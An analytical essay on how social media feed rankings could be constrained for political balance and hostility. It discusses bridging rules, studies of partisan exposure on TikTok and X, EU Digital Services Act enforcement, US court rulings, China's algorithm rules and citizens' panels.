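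A developer could adapt the name test by swapping the parties in real posts and checking whether the hostility score changes. The test works for insults, which mean the same thing whichever party they target. It works less well for policy claims, since a true statement about one party may be false or absurd about the other.

### Which groups to balance

Most American research sorts people into Democrats and Republicans, as Renault and colleagues did. Yet more than 40% of Americans tell Gallup that they are independents. Many of them lean towards a party, but a bridging rule that counts approval in two camps leaves out those who lean towards neither. A post could score well because both parties' supporters like it, even if most independents think it is wrong.

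Countries with several parties need a different rule, and the possible rules give very different results. Suppose four parties have the support of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10% of users. Post P has the approval of 70%, 65% and 60% of supporters of the three larger parties, but only 10% of supporters of the smallest. Post Q has the approval of 40% of each party's supporters.

| Rule | Post P | Post Q |
|---|---|---|
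| Lowest approval in any party | 10% | 40% |
| Average approval of all users | 60.5% | 40% |
| Product of the four rates | 0.027 | 0.026 |

Ranking by the lowest approval gives even the smallest party a veto, and a party that split in two would get two vetoes. Ranking by the average lets the larger parties outvote everyone else, which bridging should prevent. Ranking by the product of the parties' approval rates hardly distinguishes between the posts. One compromise is to require majority approval in parties that together represent three quarters of users. Under that rule, Post P would pass and Post Q would fail, but the same small party could lose every time.

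Combining the parties into a left bloc and a right bloc would restore the simple two-sided rule, but it would also group moderate conservatives with the far right. A post might then fail because moderate conservatives and the far right both disliked it, but for opposite reasons.

### How outsiders measure balance between parties

Outsiders can't see a platform's scores, so they compare how much exposure each party gets. The simplest method is to count public views. Baack (2026), in *AfD ist Partei mit größter Sichtbarkeit auf TikTok*, reports that before three German state elections in September 2026, researchers at the University of Potsdam counted the views of more than 2,700 political TikTok accounts. In Saxony-Anhalt, Ulrich Siegmund, the lead candidate of the far-right AfD, received 64.5% of all views of the state's political accounts over three months. His posts averaged about 214,000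 views. The conservative state premier, Sven Schulze, posted more often than anyone else in the state, but his posts averaged 5,600 views.

The cause is unclear from the figures. TikTok's algorithm may favour Siegmund, but he may also have had a larger following to begin with or paid for reach, and some people may watch his videos to argue with him.

*Der Siegmund-Faktor* (Weizenbaum-Institut, 2026) reports first results from 340 people in Saxony-Anhalt and Berlin who donated records of the videos they watched. In the two weeks before their elections, they watched 572,506 videos, of which 1,388, or 0.2%, came from the 197 party-political accounts in the study. About half of the donors saw at least one such video. Siegmund's personal account received 53% of the views that went to AfD accounts.

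That works out at about four party videos per person, out of nearly 1,700. Limiting the exposure of each party's accounts would therefore change very little of what people see, even with one politician so dominant. The donors aren't representative of TikTok users, and the count leaves out political videos from other accounts, which the institute plans to identify with a classifier. The institute has now collected more than 2,000 donations from across Germany and can compare states that held elections with states that didn't over the same period.

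Data donation records what real users saw, but their own habits helped to shape it. Researchers can remove that influence by using sock puppets. For *TikTok's recommendations skewed towards Republican content during the 2024 U.S. presidential race*, Ibrahim, Jang and colleagues (2025) created 21 new accounts each week that appeared to be in New York, Texas or Georgia. Most watched up to 400 videos favouring one party on the first day, then spent six days watching whatever TikTok recommended. Three language models labelled the videos that had English transcripts, about 23% of the total, and the researchers used the majority label.

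Accounts that started with Republican videos received about 11.8% more recommendations matching their party than the Democratic accounts did. The Democratic accounts received about 7.5% more from the opposite party. Smaller tests have also found more right-wing material. *Rabble-Rousers in the New King's Court* (2025) cites a test with 120 automated accounts that found a right-wing lean in X's feed. Before Poland's 2025 presidential election, the campaign group Global Witness found that TikTok showed the group's test accounts five times as much content supporting the nationalist Karol Nawrocki as supporting the centrist Rafał Trzaskowski, according to Brussels Signal's *Flawed methods or right wing tilt* (2025).

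A platform could produce such results while applying the same rule to everyone. Global Witness itself argued that right-wing posts tend to attract more engagement. If so, a feed that ranks by engagement will show more of them. Ibrahim and colleagues found that the TikTok skew remained after they accounted for likes, shares, comments, views and followers. But they couldn't see how long real users watched each video, which may affect the ranking more.

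Videos attacking the other party caused most of the skew, so a limit on hostile videos might reduce the skew without mentioning any party. To check that such a limit was even-handed, an auditor would need videos from each party that raters on both sides consider equally hostile. The auditor would also need the platform to turn the limit on and off, since no one else can, and would then compare how much reach each party's videos lose when it is on.

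## Who may set the constraint and who can enforce it

A limit on a feed protects citizens only while the platform keeps it on. The company, a legislature or a panel of citizens could set the limit, and some governments have taken that power for themselves.

### Companies can drop what they adopt

There is a strong practical case for letting companies set the constraint themselves. Their engineers know the system, can test a change on a million users within days and can undo it if it goes wrong. This arrangement also avoids having a government judge political speech. Critics say companies have no mandate to choose political aims. Apart from that objection, it is uncertain how long a company's choice will last.

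In January 2021 Mark Zuckerberg told investors that Facebook's users did not want politics and fighting to take over their feeds. The next month Facebook began showing some users less political content, and later that year it gave predicted comments and shares less weight in ranking political posts. The Wall Street Journal reported in 2023 that politics had fallen from about 6% of what users saw around the 2020 election to less than 3%. In February 2024 Instagram and Threads stopped recommending political posts to users from accounts they didn't follow, unless they asked for them.

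In January 2025, two weeks before Donald Trump returned to office, Meta ended professional fact-checking in the United States and announced that it would reverse its earlier cut to political content, tailoring the amount to each user. Joel Kaplan, its policy chief, called the earlier approach "pretty blunt". That was fair, since a cut to all political content affects voting guides as much as insults. But Meta justified both the cut and the reversal by what users wanted, and no American law required it to show how either would affect political debate. Meta's Oversight Board, which can overturn decisions on individual posts but doesn't control ranking, complained that the company had announced the 2025 changes hastily.

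At Twitter, the owner's wishes were enough to change the ranking algorithm. In February 2023, a post by Elon Musk about the Super Bowl got fewer views than one by President Biden. According to the newsletter Platformer, about 80 engineers then worked on the problem, and the system began multiplying the score of Musk's posts by 1,000. With that multiplier, a post that would have scored 0.001 scores 1, which is higher than almost any post ranked on its likes and replies.

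### What European law asks of platforms

The European Union's *Digital Services Act* (2022) takes part of the decision away from companies whose services have more than 45 million monthly users in the EU. Article 34 requires them to assess the "systemic risks" of their services, including the algorithms, at least once a year and before launching anything likely to have a critical impact on those risks. The risks include harm to civic discourse, elections and fundamental rights such as non-discrimination and free expression. Article 35 requires the companies to reduce these risks, for instance by changing their recommenders, and Article 38 requires them to offer a version of each recommender that doesn't use profiling. The European Commission, the EU's executive, can fine a company up to 6% of its worldwide turnover.

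The act doesn't define civic discourse or limit how hostile or one-sided a feed may be. For elections, the European Commission's *Commission Guidelines for providers of Very Large Online Platforms* (2024) recommend giving users meaningful control over their feeds and making disinformation less prominent, but they set no numerical limits for feeds. This vagueness keeps officials from deciding what counts as good politics. It also leaves each company to describe its own risks, choose its own remedy and judge the result.

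TikTok uses "dispersion models" to avoid recommending a series of similar videos that are harmless individually but may be harmful together. Isola (2026), in *Can the EU Make TikTok Take Responsibility for Its Rabbit Holes?*, points out that TikTok's 2025 risk report doesn't state how much repetition TikTok tolerates. TikTok cites the removal of videos that broke its rules as evidence that the remaining risk is only medium. But those removals can't show whether the dispersion models work, because the models deal with videos that don't break the rules.

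A company can also leave a system out of its assessment. Vergnolle (2026), in *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU’s Digital Services Act*, found that none of X's three annual reports assessed its AI model Grok as a risk, although X had built Grok into the platform.

Regulators have given companies little guidance on what counts as a good remedy. Their second annual overview of risks and remedies, quoted in datalawgy's *DSA tracker #10*, describes what platforms report doing without singling out any practice as "best" or "good".

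### What the Commission has decided about elections

The Commission has opened cases on political content against three companies. By early November 2026, it had published no finding on elections or civic discourse in any of those cases.

| Company | What the Commission is examining | Opened | Result on these points |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | Its measures against manipulation, including Community Notes, and the risks of its recommender | December 2023, widened in January 2026 | None yet |
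| Meta | Its demotion of political posts, and its handling of deceptive adverts and disinformation | April 2024 | None yet |
| TikTok | Manipulation of its recommender, and its rules on political advertising | December 2024 | None yet |

The TikTok case began with Romania's presidential election in November 2024. Călin Georgescu, an independent, won the first round, but the constitutional court annulled the result on 6 December after intelligence services reported Russian interference. Eleven days later the European Commission opened its case (*Commission opens formal proceedings against TikTok on election risks*, 2024). The Commission promised to treat the matter as a priority, but the law sets no deadline. In October 2026, after Romania had elected a president, a Commission spokesman said that it was still asking TikTok for large amounts of evidence and that other European elections might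 supply more, according to DailyBusiness.ro's *Comisia Europeană anchetează TikTok în contextul alegerilor din România* (2026).

The Commission has reached decisions about X and TikTok, but on other subjects. In December 2025 it fined X €120 million, the first penalty under the act, for misleading blue checkmarks, a poor advert archive and obstructing researchers who wanted data. Chapman (2026), in *Europe's Summer of Digital Services Act Enforcement Targets Platform Design*, reports that in July 2026 the Commission accepted X's plan to fix the archive and the data access. TikTok settled a complaint about its advert archive with binding commitments. An archive helps outsiders see who pays for political adverts, but it doesn't change how TikTok ranks videos.

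The European Commission's November 2026 finding against TikTok, *Commission preliminarily finds TikTok’s ‘For You’ feed in breach*, comes closer to addressing ranking. It concerns "rabbit holes", in which watching some videos about sadness or body image brings more of the same. The finding is provisional and deals with mental health, but its reasoning could also apply to politics, because the Commission objects to the accumulation of individually permissible videos, and one-sided political videos accumulate in the same way. It would be harder to apply there, since a regulator can ask doctors how repeated videos about self-harm affect a depressed teenager but has no comparable authority to consult on how many political party videos are too many.

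The Commission suspected that Meta might be damaging civic discourse by demoting political posts. So a company could face an investigation for showing too much divisive politics or for showing too little politics of any kind. Meta announced in January 2025 that it was ending the policy, before the Commission had reached a view.

The X case may become the most relevant to ranking because it now covers X's switch to a recommender based on Grok (PPC Land, *Europe confronts X over Grok risks*). It is also the most exposed to politics. X has asked the EU's General Court to annul the fine, and in September 2026 the US Justice Department applied to support X (Cook and Chan, 2026, *EU vows to defend its stand against X*). Jóźwiak (2025), in *Waiting for the DSA's Big Enforcement Moment*, had already attributed the slow pace of enforcement partly to tension with Washington and partly to the complexity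 of the law.

The Commission has moved faster on shopping. In 2026 it fined the online marketplaces Temu €200 million and AliExpress €550 million over illegal products. Sarah K (2026) explains in *What the first half of 2026 tells us about DSA enforcement*, a review for the campaign group Center for Countering Digital Hate, that Temu had based its assessment on general information about online shopping and had not examined whether its own recommender promoted illegal goods. The Commission can therefore punish a careless assessment, but in that case it had a standard to apply, because the law defines which toys and chargers are illegal.

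Article 38 is also easier to enforce because a judge can check compliance by opening the app. The Dutch digital rights group Bits of Freedom sued Meta because Facebook and Instagram kept returning users to the personalised feed after they had chosen another. In October 2025, weeks before a general election, a court in Amsterdam ordered Meta to remember the choice or pay €100,000 a day. Meta said it would appeal.

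### Why an American legislature could do less

In the United States, the First Amendment limits what a legislature can require of a feed. Florida and Texas passed laws in 2021 to stop large platforms from suppressing conservatives. The Texas law banned moderation based on viewpoint, and the Florida law restricted how platforms could treat posts by and about political candidates. In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court sent both cases back because the lower courts had not considered everything the laws covered. The majority also said that a platform exercises editorial judgement, much as a newspaper does, when it selects and orders posts by its own standards, and that a state may not override that judgement to achieve a better balance of views.

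A law that capped one side's share of each feed at 75% would probably fail this test, since its purpose would be to correct the balance, but a platform that adopted the same cap voluntarily would be protected. The Court left open whether the protection extends to feeds that respond only to users' behaviour, without applying any standards set by the platform. An engagement feed might therefore have less protection than one with a democratic constraint, although all large platforms apply some standards of their own in ranking.

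Lower courts have since applied the ruling differently. In *Anderson v. TikTok* (2024), a federal appeals court reasoned that if recommendations are the platform's own speech, the platform can be liable for them. It allowed a mother to sue over a dangerous "challenge" that TikTok had recommended to her daughter, who died attempting it. In September 2025, another appeals court let California enforce most of a law that restricts personalised feeds for children, because the industry had not shown that such feeds are always expressive.

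Even a duty to report can fail in court. California required platforms to explain twice a year how they defined hate speech, extremism and disinformation. In *X Corp. v. Bonta* (2024), an appeals court found that the requirement probably violated the First Amendment because it forced companies to speak about contested political categories. The state later dropped it. An American copy of Article 34 would face the same objection. A duty to offer a feed without profiling would have a better chance because it doesn't depend on what any post says.

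### China's rules as a test

Since March 2022 China has had rules specifically for recommendation algorithms. Some resemble European law. Companies must let people switch off personalised recommendations or delete the labels attached to users. They may not design addictive algorithms or use fake accounts to manipulate rankings. In late 2024 the authorities ran a campaign against "information cocoons", their term for feeds that narrow what people see.

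The same rules require companies to uphold "mainstream values" and spread "positive energy". Companies must favour material that fits those values on front pages, lists of trending searches and other prominent places. Those whose services can influence public opinion or mobilise people must register details of their algorithms with the state. In practice the Communist Party decides which values are mainstream, and no opposition party or independent court can overrule it.

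China's rules are a useful test for any argument that the state should choose a feed's values. A Chinese official could also argue that every ranking promotes some values, that these values affect society, and that a public authority should therefore choose them. A defender of state-set constraints needs further conditions that China's rules don't meet. One could be that the rule covers conduct, such as insults to any party, instead of opinions. Others could be that courts can strike the rule down and that voters can remove the people who wrote it.

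The Digital Services Act meets the condition about courts, since X is challenging its fine in court. It does less well on precision, because "negative effects on civic discourse" could describe almost anything a government dislikes. The Commission has so far left companies to interpret the phrase, but the wording would not stop a less restrained Commission from interpreting it itself.

### Letting citizens choose the aim

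Citizens' panels are meant to avoid both dangers. At a 2022 event, Jonathan Stray argued that platforms and governments each have a biased view of regulation, and that surveying "mini-publics" would be a better way to find legitimate policies, according to the Schwartz Reisman Institute's *Building democracy into recommender systems will require new tools and frameworks*. Taylor Owen, who has run citizens' assemblies in Canada, said there that people who arrive expecting to disagree often reach a reasonable middle ground.

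A panel can set a ceiling without understanding neural networks. Suppose seven members look at sample feeds, and each names the largest share of political posts that may be hostile: 0%, 2%, 5%, 5%, 10%, 20% and 100%. The median is 5%, but the average is 20%, mostly because one member wants no limit. If members prefer ceilings closer to their own, no other ceiling would beat 5% in a head-to-head majority vote, and nobody can move the median towards their own choice by exaggerating. With 150 members drawn at random, the panel's median would fall between the 42nd and 58th percentiles of the whole population's answers 95% of the time.

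The best-documented trial of this kind concerned food donations, not politics. *WeBuildAI* (2019), by Min Kyung Lee and colleagues, describes work with a Pittsburgh charity that sends surplus food to local organisations. Donors, volunteers, recipients and staff each helped build a model of how they would choose between recipients. A vote among the models then ranked the recipients for each donation. In a test on past donations, this method would have sent food to needier areas than the staff's own choices had, without making journeys noticeably longer. Participants felt the models represented their beliefs.

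That trial supports the claim that ordinary people can set the aims of a ranking algorithm. But the participants shared a purpose and knew the charity's work, whereas citizens disagree about what political debate is for. No large platform is known to have let a representative panel set the ranking weights for its feed.

From 2009, Facebook's users could vote to reject changes to its policies, but the result was binding only if 30% of active users took part. In the last vote, in December 2012, 88% of the 668,872 voters opposed a set of changes to its rules on data and governance. Facebook had about a billion users, so a binding result required about 300 million votes. The company made the changes, including one that abolished the votes. A randomly chosen panel avoids the turnout problem, but it doesn't stop the company from ignoring the panel's answer. Meta was free to do so when it consulted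 about 6,000 people in 32 countries on bullying in virtual reality in 2022.

A panel can also vote for something unfair. If most members tolerate insults to a small religious group, the ceiling they set will allow those insults, so the law needs to limit what a panel may decide.

### A duty that somebody can check

Lawmakers can require an outcome, such as a feed that does not increase hostility, or a process, such as assessing risks, giving reasons or answering complaints.

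Process duties can have measurable effects. In Europe, a platform that removes or demotes a post for breaking its rules must normally tell the author why and allow a complaint. Users contested 165 million moderation decisions in two years and platforms reversed 30% of them, according to Agence Europe's *In Europe, DSA has been used past 2 years*. People contest the decisions they think are wrong, so the error rate among all decisions is probably lower. The right to an explanation also partly answers the charge that ranking is hidden manipulation, at least for people whose posts are demoted, though their readers still don't know which posts they missed.

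Process requirements are weak because a company can complete every step and change nothing. Large platforms must pay for an independent audit every year, and Compact's *Navigating the next phase of the Digital Services Act* counts 23 services in the second round of audits. An auditor can confirm that TikTok has a dispersion model but, without a stated limit on repetition, can't confirm that the model does enough.

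An outcome duty would be very hard to enforce for political attitudes, although it looks stronger. The effects found in months-long experiments are so small that only very large trials can detect them reliably. A platform in court could always blame any change in attitudes on the election, the economy or television. The regulator would also have to decide which attitudes citizens ought to have, and a government can use that power to promote its own ideology, as China does through its rules for recommendation algorithms.

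A duty on outputs avoids most of these difficulties. The law could require each company to publish a numerical limit in advance, such as the largest share of hostile posts in anyone's weekly political feed, and then to keep to it. Suppose a company promises that fewer than 1% of feeds will exceed its limit. If an auditor draws 300 feeds at random and none exceeds it, the promise is probably true. Were 1% of feeds over the limit, the chance of drawing 300 clean ones would be

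0.99³⁰⁰ ≈ 5%

To do this, the auditor needs the feeds and people to label the posts independently of the company's classifier. Outside researchers also need data. Article 40 of the Digital Services Act lets approved researchers request a platform's internal data to study systemic risks, and detailed rules for these requests have applied since October 2025. Researchers can ask for the results of the platform's own experiments, which is the closest they can get to switching a constraint on and off themselves.

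If a company misses its limit, the regulator needs a remedy that doesn't involve choosing posts. It could order repairs, fine the company, or require it to default to a feed without profiling until the repairs work. Chapman recommends independent monitoring of specific outcomes after a decision, and cites the trustee who oversees AliExpress's commitments as an early model.

A company could publish a limit so loose that it never has to act, but publication would at least let users and journalists compare platforms. A legislature could instead have a citizens' panel choose the limit, within bounds that protect minorities. American courts would probably not let a legislature impose such a limit on political posts, but an American company could accept one in a contract or a settlement, as Meta did when it agreed to numerical targets and an outside reviewer for its housing adverts.
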